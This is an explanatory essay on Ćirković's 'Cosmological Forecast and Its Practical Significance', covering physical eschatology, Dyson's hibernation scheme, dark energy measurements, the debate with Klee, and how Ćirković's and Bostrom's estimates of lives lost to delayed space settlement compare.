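# Ćirković's "Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance" and physical eschatology

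## The physics of the far future before Ćirković's paper

*Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002) is a short paper by Milan Ćirković, an astronomer at the Astronomical Observatory in Belgrade. Ćirković argued that cosmology bears on practical decisions long before the extremely distant future, which is the only time most people think it might matter. If humanity wants to make the most of its potential, what astronomers learn about the fate of the universe should affect how soon people start to settle space, because delay would lose some of that potential.

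The paper came out in September 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, an online journal of transhumanism (the movement to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology). Ćirković then expanded it into *Forecast for the Next Eon*, which *Foundations of Physics* published in 2004. The longer version uses numbered assumptions and equations to state some things that the first only mentions in passing. Both versions rely on about thirty years of other people's results and add no new physics.

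### A timetable for the universe

Those results belong to physical eschatology, the branch of physics that studies the future of astrophysical objects and of the universe as a whole. Ćirković's *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography published in the *American Journal of Physics* in 2003, calls the field a counterpart and a complement to ordinary cosmology. In theology, "eschatology" means the doctrine of last things, such as death and judgment. The astrophysicist Martin Rees borrowed the word in 1969 for the title of a paper about a collapsing universe, and Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin used "physical eschatology" as the name of the field in 1997. Ćirković defends the field by arguing that the laws of physics, with minor exceptions, do not distinguish past from future, so theorists have no good reason to prefer the past. That seems fair for theory, but claims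 about the early universe are much easier to check, because it left radiation that telescopes can detect.

Adams and Laughlin gave the field its standard timetable in *A Dying Universe* (1997). They assumed that the laws of physics stay constant, which they called an article of faith, and that physicists already know all the relevant laws. The times are so long that they counted in powers of ten. In the table below, the dates for stars, galaxies and protons are theirs, and the two black-hole lifetimes come from Ćirković's Resource Letter.

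| Age of the universe (years) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | The present |
| 10¹² to 10¹³ | Galaxies use up the gas that forms new stars |
| about 10¹³ | The smallest ordinary stars burn out |
| 10¹⁵ to 10²⁵ | Galaxies throw out most of their dead stars, and the rest fall into black holes |
| 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ | Protons decay, if they decay at all, and the dead stars dissolve |
| about 10⁶⁵ | A black hole with the mass of the Sun finishes evaporating |
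| about 10⁹⁸ | A black hole with the mass of a galaxy finishes evaporating |

The era of shining stars has hardly begun. Adams and Laughlin estimate that about 80 percent of all stars ever formed are so small and burn so slowly that they have not yet changed much. Stars leave behind white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are very dense and no longer burn, and black holes. Black holes lose mass by Hawking radiation, an extremely faint glow that Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974.

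More recently, Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom (2024) calculated in *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants* that any massive object should evaporate in roughly the way a black hole does, because curved spacetime is enough to produce the radiation. The lifetime depends mainly on density. A neutron star lasts about 10⁶⁸ years and a white dwarf about 10⁷⁸, whereas an earlier estimate had allowed white dwarfs up to 10¹¹⁰⁰ years. Nobody has observed the effect, and Falcke and colleagues see little hope that anyone will for objects of that size. The calculation is also an approximation, and other physicists published a criticism of the method, to which Falcke and colleagues replied. The new limit matters only if protons are stable, because if they decay on Adams and Laughlin's schedule, the remnants will be gone long before 10⁶⁸ years. The calculation doesn't change the dates for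 living stars, which matter most to Ćirković's argument.

### Dyson's plan for living forever

Adams and Laughlin deliberately left life out of their survey. Eighteen years earlier, the physicist Freeman Dyson had made it central to *Time Without End* (1979), where he asked whether life could survive forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. His tentative answer was yes. Ćirković took up Dyson's question and used some of his numbers.

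Dyson first had to assume either that consciousness depends on the particular molecules in a brain or that it depends only on their structure. In the first case, life needs warmth and liquid water, and it ends when the fuel in its galaxy runs out. In the second, life could move into another material, perhaps a computer or a cloud of charged dust. Dyson assumed the second, and said he did so because he was an optimist.

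Dyson next proposed what he called the biological scaling hypothesis. If a living creature were copied quantum state by quantum state, with every energy in the copy and the temperature of its surroundings multiplied by the same factor λ, the copy would be alive and have the same experiences as the original, but its vital functions would run at λ times the speed. If λ were one half, for example, they would run at half the speed. The idea is plausible because, under the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, halving every energy makes everything take twice as long. Dyson admitted that no experiment could test the hypothesis. He also pointed out that it describes a series of different snakes, each built for its own temperature, rather than one snake getting cold.

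A creature at half the temperature has half as many thoughts per hour, so ordinary time is a poor measure of how much living it does. Dyson replaced it with subjective time, u:

u(t) = f ∫ T(t′) dt′, taken from 0 to t

Here T is the creature's temperature, and f is a constant equal to 1/(300 kelvin × 1 second). A creature at 300 kelvin, near human body temperature, therefore lives through one unit of subjective time per second. Dyson thought of these units as moments of consciousness.

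He then defined a creature's "complexity", Q, as the entropy it produces per unit of subjective time. Entropy is a measure of disorder and can be counted in bits. A human being gives off about 200 watts of heat at 300 kelvin, and a moment of consciousness lasts about a second. Each moment therefore releases 200 joules, which produces about 0.67 joules per kelvin of entropy, so Q for a human is roughly 10²³ bits. Q covers only a single moment; Dyson described it as the information a creature must process to live long enough to say "Cogito, ergo sum". For the human species as a whole he got 10³³ bits. Ćirković later used the figure for one human to convert wasted energy into a number of lost lives.

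With these definitions, a creature uses energy at the rate

m = k f Q T²

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. One factor of T is there because producing a given amount of entropy takes less energy when the creature is colder. The other is there because a colder creature lives more slowly. If it halves its temperature, it has half as many moments per hour but uses only a quarter of the energy, so each moment costs half as much. A society that kept cooling down could apparently stretch a fixed supply of energy over an unlimited number of moments.

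Dyson showed why this fails. A living thing has to get rid of its waste heat, and in cold, empty space it can do so only by radiating. The most it can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, while the heat it produces falls only with the square, so a society that keeps cooling eventually produces heat faster than it can lose it. This sets a minimum working temperature of about (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² kelvin, where N is the number of electrons in the society's radiator. For humanity, with the electrons in the Earth's biosphere, the minimum is about 10⁻²¹ kelvin. A minimum temperature means a minimum rate of energy use, so a finite supply eventually runs out.

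Dyson's solution was hibernation. The society lives for a while, then switches off its metabolism while the radiator stays warm and keeps shedding heat. As the universe ages, the society spends a smaller and smaller fraction of its time awake. Suppose both this fraction and the temperature fall as t^(−α). Then the rate of experience falls as t^(−2α), and its sum over all future time is infinite as long as α is less than 1/2. Energy use falls as t^(−3α), and its sum is finite as long as α is greater than 1/3. Any value between the two gives endless experience for a finite amount of energy. Dyson picked 3/8. By his estimate, a society as complex as present-day humanity would need 6 × 10³⁷ ergs to last forever, about what he said the Sun radiates in eight hours.

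With α at 3/8, subjective time grows without limit, but only as the fourth root of the age of the universe, so a society would have to wait until the universe was sixteen times older to double its total experience. With a finite number of atoms, it would also run out of digital memory. Dyson suggested analog memory instead, such as storing information in the angle between two stars and measuring that angle to more and more digits as the universe expands. He called his conclusions partial and preliminary, and had no answer for what could serve as a nerve or a brain at such low temperatures.

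### What acceleration changed

In Dyson's universe, gravity slows the expansion. Dyson calculated that the number of galaxies an observer there can see grows with the square of time. In 1998 two teams measuring distant supernovae (exploding stars) found that the expansion of the real universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, usually written Λ, which is a constant energy density of empty space. It accounts for about 70 percent of the energy in the universe.

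In such a universe, a signal sent now from beyond a certain distance, called the event horizon, can never reach us because the space in between expands too fast for light to cross. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), put this distance at about 18 billion light years. They assumed that gravity holds together the Local Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that contains the Milky Way, and estimated what happens to the galaxies outside it. In about 150 billion years, expansion will stretch the light from those galaxies by a factor of 5,000. In a little over two trillion years, the factor will pass 10⁵³, and even the most energetic gamma rays will have wavelengths longer than the horizon is wide. Distant galaxies will in effect disappear while the smallest stars are still burning. A civilization can then use only the matter and energy inside its own region,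 however long it lasts.

Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed in 1977 that a cosmic event horizon gives off faint radiation, as a black hole does, so space in an accelerating universe never cools to absolute zero. The lowest temperature space can reach is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, according to the formula Ćirković gives in his expanded paper.

This is very cold, but Krauss and Starkman saw that having a minimum temperature ruins Dyson's plan, which needs the temperature to keep falling forever. On Dyson's formulas, a moment of experience uses about k × Q × T of energy. With T stuck at its minimum, a human moment uses roughly 10⁻³⁰ joules, so any finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of moments. Hibernation does not help, since it spreads the moments out without reducing the energy each one uses. No one can live off the horizon's radiation either, because keeping a body colder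 than the radiation takes more free energy (energy that can still do work) than one could ever get back.

A society that starts at 300 kelvin today and follows Dyson's cooling schedule would not reach the minimum temperature of 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin until the universe is about 10⁹⁶ years old. By then the stars will have been dead for almost all of the universe's history. Any cosmological reason to hurry must therefore come from the horizon and the burning of the stars, not from the minimum temperature.

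Krauss and Starkman also claimed more broadly that life cannot be eternal in any expanding universe. They argued that a hibernating society needs an alarm clock to wake it, that the clock uses energy, and that any clock with a finite number of parts will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. They also argued that a mind with limited memory must sometimes erase things, which produces heat, and that a finite system has only a finite number of lower-energy states to pass through as it loses that heat. If thinking is computing, the number of thoughts is finite.

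According to Clément Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied by showing that the core of his argument survives if life is thought of as an analog computer rather than a digital one. But Vidal also reports, citing Dyson, that the plan does not work if the acceleration continues. The argument therefore survives only for the universe Dyson originally described, which does not seem to be ours. Some doubt remains because nobody knows what causes the acceleration. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002), Freese and Kinney tried to show that hibernation could still work under kinds of acceleration other than a plain cosmological constant. Ćirković, whose own argument assumes the plain constant, listed their attempt in his Resource Letter without taking a side.

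### Counting moments

Krauss and Starkman thought their limits were probably of more philosophical than practical interest, because civilizations could last 10⁵⁰ years or more before reaching them. Ćirković thought there was a practical side, and to show it he needed a way to measure how much a civilization gains or loses. He took his unit from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was working on the different problem of what people can infer from finding themselves alive at a particular time.

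Bostrom's self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers in some suitable group, called the reference class. Its most famous use is the Doomsday Argument. Suppose you are roughly the 60 billionth human born. That would be unremarkable if 100 billion humans ever live, but very unlikely if 10¹⁸ do, so according to the argument you should raise your estimate of the chance that humanity ends soon. Ćirković did not need this conclusion and set it aside, but he was interested in a correction Bostrom made to how observers are counted.

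Observers are not equal units, since one may live for a day and another for a million years. Bostrom therefore divided each life into observer-moments, brief stretches of one observer's conscious experience, and restated the rule so that you reason as if your present moment were a random pick from all observer-moments. Ćirković gives the example of people who become immortal and stop having children. The Doomsday Argument would then be right, in a way, that few humans are still to be born, yet nothing bad would have happened and most human experience would lie ahead. Counting observer-moments includes this future experience, while counting people leaves it out.

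Counting moments also fits well with Dyson's physics. Nobody knows how long future minds will live or how fast they will think, but a change in either only raises or lowers the number of moments. Ćirković wrote Θ for the total over a civilization's whole history and supposed that advanced civilizations would try to make it as large as possible. He added this supposition himself, since Bostrom's rule is about how to reason and does not make more moments better than fewer. In the expanded version, Ćirković calls it a conjecture and admits that its validity is "highly uncertain".

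## A civilization learns that its universe is accelerating

### The total and its limits

Ćirković wrote the total, Θ, as an integral over time:

Θ = ∫ N(t) ⟨σ(t)⟩ dt, taken from t_min to t_max

Here N(t) is the number of observers alive at time t, and ⟨σ(t)⟩ is the average density of their observer-moments, meaning the number each observer has per unit of time. A billion observers who each have one moment per second for a century add about 3 × 10¹⁸ to the total. Ćirković had no theory of how σ would develop and assumed only that it never reaches zero and changes more slowly than an exponential.

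Cosmology enters the formula in two places. One is the limits of the integral, since a civilization cannot begin before there are stars with enough heavy elements for life to evolve, and it cannot outlast its universe. The other is N. Ćirković supposed that the largest possible number of observers is proportional to the energy they use:

N_max(t) ∝ q ∫ dV ∫ ρ dt

The integrals run over the volume the civilization occupies and over the time from t_min to t. Here ρ is the density of usable energy, and q, which is less than 1, is the efficiency with which the civilization extracts it. Cosmology determines how much energy there is and how much matter gravity gathers into stars and galaxies. Ćirković set only a maximum for N because the actual number depends on social factors, which he left out.

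Taken literally, this maximum never falls, even after the civilization has used up its fuel. A direct limit on Θ is more useful. By Dyson's formulas, a moment of experience uses about k × Q × T of energy, so a civilization that captures a fraction q of an energy supply E can have at most about qE/(kQT) moments. Ćirković does not state this limit, but it makes his story easier to follow. Θ can be infinite only if the energy supply grows without end or the temperature keeps falling.

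Ćirković supposes that civilizations tend to maximize Θ. In the expanded version, he labels this supposition Conjecture (\*) and adds the condition that other things are equal. His reason is that a civilization needs observer-moments to achieve any other goal. That is true, but it supports a much weaker claim than the conjecture. A civilization that cares about music needs some people to write and hear it, but it need not want as many people as physics allows. Ćirković softens the conjecture by adding that maximizing Θ need only be one of several goals.

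### The story

Ćirković imagines a civilization whose astronomy develops much as ours did. The civilization discovers a theory of curved spacetime, then the expansion of the universe, then the radiation left over from the hot early stages. Its cosmologists conclude that space is almost exactly flat and contains only ordinary matter. They can't tell whether the universe is very slightly closed or very slightly open, but most theorists favor open, which would mean there are infinitely many galaxies.

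This universe has no event horizon, so the civilization can collect energy from an ever-larger volume. Its counterpart to Dyson calculates that life can go on forever by cooling down. A few bold cosmologists hope to extract energy from shear, a difference in expansion rate between directions. People expect Θ to be infinite and see no reason to rush into space. They turn to the quality of life, individual development and art, and "everybody is happy and relaxed."

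Then two projects measure the distances to far-off objects of known brightness, and the results contradict the accepted picture. After years or decades of argument, astronomers agree that matter makes up only 0.1 of the total density and that a cosmological constant, Λ, makes up the other 0.9. The universe therefore has an event horizon, which limits the energy supply, and a minimum temperature, which rules out the plan to keep cooling. Exponential expansion also smooths away the shear that the civilization had hoped to use. Θ is finite, but the civilization can still last for an extremely long time, "but only if one starts early enough," and Ćirković expects heavy investment in interstellar and even intergalactic travel.

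Ćirković intended the parallel with our own history. Λ makes up about 0.7 of the total energy density in our universe, rather than the 0.9 in the story, but the difference matters little. By the formula in his appendix, the horizon in the story would be about 12 percent closer than ours if both universes were expanding at the same rate today.

In a variant of the story, the civilization starts from the steady-state theory, which Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed in 1948. In that theory, new matter appears everywhere at a very low rate, so new galaxies replace those that drift out of sight and the universe always looks the same. A civilization there could expect unlimited time and an unlimited number of observers. A steady-state universe also expands exponentially and has an event horizon, just as one with Λ does. The two are hard to tell apart by their expansion, since the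 deceleration parameter, the standard measure of how fast expansion slows down, is −1 in the steady-state theory and −0.85 in the story's universe with Λ. The horizon is therefore harmful only because, in a universe with Λ, nothing replaces the fuel inside it.

### Does the advice follow?

Conjecture (\*) is a prediction about what civilizations tend to do, but by his summary Ćirković is warning that too much caution about settling space may deprive humanity of a substantial fraction of the moments it could have had. This shift from prediction to advice already appears in his mathematics, where he writes the conjecture as δΘ = 0, the usual condition for finding a maximum, and says that this describes "the desired future." But even if every civilization wanted the largest possible Θ, it would not follow that we should want it.

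The advice depends on the moral premise that more experience is better. Many people would accept something like this for good experience, but Θ counts a moment of agony the same as a moment of joy. Someone who rejects the premise can accept all the physics and still see no reason to hurry.

The story's prediction has been tested once, when astronomers discovered that our own universe is accelerating. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), the physicist Joshua Frieman was planning a workshop on "missing energy" in 1997, and at first only a few dozen people signed up. When two teams announced the supernova results early the next year, everyone wanted to come, including reporters with TV cameras. But the discovery did not start a rush to colonize space. Ćirković could answer that it changed our view of the universe less than the discovery in the story did, since astronomers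 had never agreed on the earlier picture.

Without Λ, if Θ is infinite whether the civilization sets out now or in a million years, the totals are equal and can't rank one choice above the other, but this doesn't show that waiting is harmless. Suppose that in one history a billion people start living in space today, in another they start a million years later, and in both their numbers stay constant forever. Both totals are infinite, but at every date after today the early starters have had more experience, and once the late starters arrive the lead stays fixed at 10¹⁵ person-years. Anyone who compares running totals should therefore prefer the early start even without Λ. Ćirković avoids the question by assuming, in a footnote, that Θ is well defined for every history. Λ makes that assumption much safer by making the totals finite.

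It is less clear that Λ adds much urgency. Stars burn their fuel and uncaptured light is lost with or without it. Ćirković's estimate of the loss from a century's delay counts only starlight from the Local Supercluster, which he treats as gravitationally bound. The calculation does not depend on Λ, which only explains why a civilization could not make up the loss by going farther.

Λ does gradually put the galaxies outside the supercluster out of reach. The farthest place a ship traveling near light speed could still reach is about 18 billion light years away, and each year of waiting brings that limit about one light year closer, measured in today's distances. A century of waiting therefore removes roughly one part in 60 million of the reachable volume. Because that volume holds billions of galaxies, the loss comes to dozens of galaxies per century, which Ćirković's estimate leaves out.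 Judged by the number of galaxies lost, the reason to hurry is stronger than the one he gave, although the loss is almost negligible as a fraction of what is reachable.

### If dark energy is changing

All of this assumes that Λ is constant. Astronomers test the assumption by measuring w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. For a cosmological constant, w is exactly −1 at all times. Most analyses allow w to change according to a simple formula, w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to its size today.

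In 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey in Arizona, reported signs that w does change. DESI measures a standard length that sound waves in the early universe left in the spacing of galaxies. Its team combined these measurements with the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the radiation left over from that era, and with three collections of supernovae. The table shows how strongly the data favor changing dark energy, in standard deviations (σ). If Λ were constant, chance would produce a 3σ result about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually want 5σ before they call something a discovery. The first five figures are as given in *Calibration-independent consistency test of BAO and SNIa data* (2026). The last two come from *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) and *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and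 colleagues, 2026).

| Data | Preference for changing dark energy |
|---|---|
| DESI and CMB | 3.1σ |
| The same, with Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.8σ |
| The same, with Union3 supernovae | 3.8σ |
| The same, with Dark Energy Survey (DES) supernovae | 4.2σ |
| The same, with DES supernovae after recalibration | 3.2σ |
| DESI, CMB and all the main DES measurements (May 2026) | 3.0σ |
| DESI, CMB, DES galaxy spacing and 2,884 combined supernovae (September 2026) | 3.3σ |

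The strongest result, 4.2σ, fell by a full σ when the DES team corrected its supernova calibration. Calibration probably doesn't explain the whole result, though, because Abbott and colleagues still find 2.6σ without supernovae. The significance also depends on the formula chosen for w. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried five formulas in *Study of dynamical dark energy* and got between 2.1σ and 3.7σ.

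Bayesian comparisons, which penalize a theory for having extra adjustable numbers, give less support to changing dark energy, and Camilleri and colleagues find only a weak preference for it this way. *Consistency of standard cosmologies using Bayesian model comparison and tension quantification* (2026) goes further, expecting the recalibrated supernovae to shift the balance slightly back toward a constant Λ. It calls claims based on the original DES data "premature." Other cosmologists are more confident. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she was "very convinced" the universe may be expanding differently than expected. The review *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) describes a "dataset-dependent indication rather than a settled discovery," which seems about right for evidence that has stayed near 3σ.

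In 2025 a team at Yonsei University in Seoul made the separate and more radical suggestion that the expansion is not accelerating at all. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) describes this as a false alarm.

The direction of the change matters for Ćirković's argument. In the best fits, w is now above −1, so dark energy is getting weaker. His appendix shows that if Λ were a quarter as strong, the horizon would be twice as far away and the minimum temperature half as high. If dark energy faded away completely, the horizon would disappear and the relaxed civilization would have been right. If the best fit of Camilleri and colleagues is extended into the future, the acceleration ends when the universe is about 1.8 times its present size, roughly ten billion years from now. That date is not very reliable, because the formula is only a convenient way to describe the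 past.

Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and end in a "Big Crunch." In that case t_max would be finite because the universe itself would end, and a civilization would have a deadline unrelated to a horizon.

Suppose a civilization gives even a one percent chance to a future in which dark energy fades, expansion continues forever without a horizon, and Dyson's plan works. Its expected Θ is then infinite whether it leaves now or in a million years, so it again cannot use expected totals to choose between the two dates. Starlight would still go to waste in the meantime, but the civilization could no longer be sure that this waste was a permanent loss from a fixed total.

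Ćirković warned that later observations might upset the picture cosmologists settled on in the following decade or so, though he had a different cause in mind. The universe may contain irregularities larger than the region we can see, which would come into view only much later. He also cited work by the physicist Frank Tipler showing that measurements made near the Milky Way can be badly misleading. Some better evidence will come in June 2027, when the team behind the Euclid space telescope will release the data needed for cosmology (Aussel 2026, *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*). If a century's delay loses one part in 60 million of the reachable volume, waiting a few years for a better forecast loses very little.

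### The exchange with Robert Klee

The philosopher Robert Klee took a much gloomier view of the far future in *Human expunction* (2017), published in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*. He argued that the laws of physics guarantee that everything human will disappear, including every trace that we existed. He was responding to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who had treated this prospect as a metaphor, and he cited nothing by Ćirković.

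Ćirković (2019) replied in *The reports of expunction are grossly exaggerated*, a letter that first appeared online in 2017. He argued that interstellar travel is feasible and that the future is much less bleak than Klee thought. He also called Klee's pessimism dangerous, because people who believe that expansion into space is hopeless will put it off. Even a single year's delay now might cause a tremendous loss of value later, and he called such delay immoral on most ethical theories. The 2002 paper was more careful, since its advice applied only if humanity wishes to make the most of its potential, a condition the letter omits. In the letter, Ćirković also complains that enthusiasm for settling space is "immorally low," which is hard to reconcile with a conjecture that civilizations tend to maximize their observer-moments.

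Klee (2019), in *The importance of being sufficiently realistic*, a reply dated 2018, made two objections that bear on the original argument. He took the first from Karl Popper, who warned in 1957 against predicting the long-term course of human society. History is chaotic and consists largely of one-time events, so it gives no laws to extrapolate from. This objection is strong against Conjecture (\*) as a prediction but weaker against the upper limits on N and Θ, which depend on energy and hold whatever people decide to do. But Ćirković's estimate of the loss from delay also assumes that space settlement will follow essentially the same path whenever it begins, which is the sort of forecast Popper warned against.

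Klee's other objection is that a distant threat creates no duty now. The brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, and Klee thinks people will probably try to leave when the time comes. He considers this permissible but not obligatory. He asks whether Ćirković would have to call Canadians immoral if they voted 66 to 34 percent to stay and be roasted. The distance of the threat doesn't answer the argument about Θ, which concerns starlight going to waste today. The Canadian example is harder to dismiss because it raises the question of whether people do wrong by declining to create a much larger future population, which no measurement of Λ can settle.

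Ćirković had written that if the laws of nature allow something, the claim that it will never happen starts out on the same footing as the claim that it will. Klee was also right to reply that the evidence differs from case to case. A published sketch of a starship shows at most that one is possible, and is little evidence of whether anyone will build one.

The letter creates a further difficulty that Klee did not pursue. In 2002 Ćirković held that survival in a universe with Λ "cannot be indefinite," and the story depends on that claim. In the letter, he says that the laws of nature do not rule out indefinite survival and cites several proposals for achieving it, including Freese and Kinney's. If any of them works, Θ could be infinite again, which would remove the finite total that made delay look so harmful.

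## What a century of delay costs

To estimate the moments lost, Ćirković asked how much usable energy the Local Supercluster wastes while humanity delays colonizing it. Most of the waste at present is starlight that escapes into intergalactic space, where the expansion of the universe stretches it until it is useless.

### From starlight to lifetimes

Ćirković put the supercluster's light output at 10¹² times the Sun's. Over a century that comes to about 1.2 × 10⁴⁸ joules. He then worked out how much computing this energy could do. When a computer erases one bit of information and releases the heat into surroundings at temperature T, it has to spend at least kT ln 2 of energy. Physicists call this minimum Landauer's limit, after Rolf Landauer, though Ćirković cited an equivalent inequality from Léon Brillouin. He assumed that the computers would be about as cold as the cosmic microwave background,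 2.73 kelvin, where a bit costs 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. The information lost through a delay of Δt is then

ΔI = 5 × 10⁷⁰ × q × (L / 10¹² Suns) × (Δt / 100 years) × (2.73 K / T) bits

where L is the supercluster's light output. Ćirković set q, the civilization's efficiency, at 0.1, which he considered conservative, and this leaves 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits per century. Finally he divided by 10²³ bits, Dyson's figure for the complexity of one human being. The answer was 5 × 10⁴⁶ "potentially viable human lifetimes" lost for every century of delay. He printed three exclamation marks after it.

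The calculation is short because Ćirković assumed a lot. He took humanity to be the first technological civilization in the supercluster, so nobody else is using the starlight, and he supposed that our descendants will eventually settle the whole supercluster. If they can reach only part of it, he said, the estimate should be scaled down to the fraction of luminous matter they can reach.

He also assumed that settlement will follow essentially the same path whenever it starts. If settlers leave a century later and everything else stays the same, they reach every star a century later and lose another century of its light. The estimate adds up these losses across the supercluster. It doesn't require anyone to collect this century's light from the whole supercluster, which would be impossible because it is more than a hundred million light years across.

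But people who leave later might travel faster. A ship moving at half the speed of light needs 100 million years to reach a galaxy 50 million light years away. If a century of extra engineering made the ship faster by one part in a million, it would arrive on the same date as a ship that left a century earlier. For distant galaxies, which hold most of the stars, a century spent on better engines might therefore not delay arrival at all, while a century in which nobody worked on the problem would delay it by the full hundred years.

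Ćirković called his result an "absolute lower limit." The supercluster is actually several times brighter than 10¹² Suns, and the formation of black holes wastes energy too. He also left out existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A civilization on one planet is easier to destroy than one spread over many, so delay increases this risk as well as wasting energy. In the expanded version, Ćirković accounted for this by multiplying the integrand of Θ by a risk function, which he described as the cumulative probability of catastrophe up to time t. Taken literally, this gives a dangerous future more observer-moments than a safe one, so the factor must be the probability that the civilization survives to time t.

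Even with that correction, "lower limit" is the wrong name. A lower limit should hold even if things go badly, but this number holds only if humanity settles everything and builds computers that run on a tenth of all starlight and use close to the theoretical minimum energy per bit.

### Moments or lifetimes?

Ćirković also gives his estimate in lifetimes when it should be in moments of consciousness. Dyson's 10²³ bits cover only one such moment, about a second, so dividing by them gives a number of moments. The result, 5 × 10⁴⁶, is a reasonable answer to the question Ćirković had asked, which was how many observer-moments would be lost through a delay.

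An 80-year life contains about 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, so 5 × 10⁴⁶ moments make about 2 × 10³⁷ lifetimes. The published number is too high by a factor of 2.5 billion. (Under Dyson's scaling hypothesis, minds at 2.73 kelvin would run about 110 times slower than ours, and 80 years of experience would take them almost 9,000 calendar years. This doesn't change the number of lifetimes the energy can pay for.)

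The expanded version suggests another reading, because Ćirković says there that the 10²³ bits could be "program-size complexity," a measure associated with the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. An object's program-size complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a complete description of it. On this reading, 10²³ bits would be the size of a file describing a person, and the division would count how many such files the civilization could write or erase. But writing a file once is not the same as living a life. Dyson's figure also comes from body heat, and there is no reason why the shortest description of a person should be the same length.

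The published number could still be right if a human lifetime needed only 10²³ erasures, or about 4 × 10¹³ per second. That may be possible, because a computer can in principle do most of its work without erasing anything. But Ćirković did not argue for it, and Dyson's figure doesn't support it.

### Bostrom's count

Bostrom made his own estimate in 2003, in an essay about "astronomical waste", the value lost when delayed settlement leaves cosmic resources unused. He cited Ćirković's figure as a number of human lives but objected to the method behind it. Ćirković assumed that a civilization could have put the lost entropy to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing. Bostrom thought this assumption much too generous for an estimate presented as a lower bound. His objection is slightly unfair, since Ćirković counted only a tenth of the energy, but even a tenth is far more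 than any machine yet designed could use.

Bostrom started instead from published computer designs. He took the supercluster to contain 10¹³ stars and used an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ per second or fewer, and simulating enough of its surroundings to make the experience convincing adds little to that number. Each star could therefore run 10²⁵ human minds at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts roughly a century, a century's delay loses about 10³⁸ lives.

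For readers who doubt that a computer could be conscious, he added an estimate for biological humans. If an average star can support 10 billion people, a little more than the Earth does now, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and more than 10¹³ lives would be lost with each second of delay.

| Estimate | Lives lost per century of delay |
|---|---|
| Ćirković, as published | 5 × 10⁴⁶ |
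| Ćirković, with moments converted into 80-year lives | 2 × 10³⁷ |
| Bostrom, simulated minds | about 10³⁸ |
| Bostrom, biological humans | about 10²³ |

Ćirković's estimate looks hundreds of millions of times larger than Bostrom's before the conversion, but is about five times smaller after it. The count that Bostrom offered as the cautious one is therefore the higher of the two. The methods nearly agree for a star as bright as the Sun, which could support the equivalent of 1.6 × 10²⁵ people living at normal speed by Ćirković's method and 10²⁵ by Bostrom's. Most of the difference between the totals arises because Bostrom counted 10¹³ stars and gave them all the same computing power, while Ćirković counted 10¹² Suns' worth of light. Ćirković's method is safer here because most stars are much dimmer than the Sun.

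Ćirković's and Bostrom's estimates agree partly by luck. In both calculations, one second of human experience takes a few dozen joules of starlight, 26 for Ćirković and 38 for Bostrom. But Bostrom assumes over a million times more energy per operation than Ćirković assumes per bit, and a million times fewer operations per second of experience than Ćirković assumes bits, so the differences nearly cancel. Either the energy figure or the number of operations or bits could be wrong by several powers of ten. The biological count uses neither, but it requires building homes for 10 billion people around every star.

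Ćirković still used the larger number in 2019. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, his reply to the philosopher Émile Torres, calls Bostrom's assumption conservative and puts the loss at "likely on the order of" 10⁴⁶ lives rather than 10³⁸. If the 10⁴⁶ figure counts moments rather than lives, this compares seconds with lifetimes.

### Using energy now or saving it

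All these estimates assume that a civilization uses energy as soon as it collects it. But Landauer's limit falls with temperature, and the universe is getting colder. In 2017 Ćirković and his colleagues argued that an advanced civilization would therefore do better to save its energy for later.

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) addresses the Fermi question of why we see no aliens when the universe has had so much time to produce them. It proposes that they might be sleeping through the present warm era of the universe, as some animals sleep through hot summers, which biologists call aestivation. A civilization would first expand quickly to secure its raw materials, then shut almost everything down.

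The background radiation will keep cooling for about 1.4 trillion years, until it reaches the minimum temperature set by the event horizon. By then, a joule will be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that converting the Earth's mass alone into energy and using it then would support more computing than burning the whole observable universe now. A civilization would also gain far more by waiting within one supercluster than by settling everything else it could reach and using the energy early.

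They did not expect anyone to gain the full factor of 10³⁰. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum tunnelling rather than heat causes most of the errors in stored data, so further cooling stops helping in the same way. The universe reaches that temperature in about 270 billion years, and the gain by then is a factor of roughly 300 million. Working at the lowest temperature would also be extremely slow. In their most extreme case, the civilization must wait 10¹⁷ years to shed the heat from erasing a single bit.

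Waiting would also split up the civilization. Sandberg and colleagues expect the Local Group, the small galaxy group that includes the Milky Way, to separate from the rest of the supercluster and be completely cut off in about 100 billion years. Ćirković's earlier papers treated the supercluster as one bound object whose energy a single civilization could manage. Settlers would still have plenty of time to collect the light, but they could not pool what they had saved.

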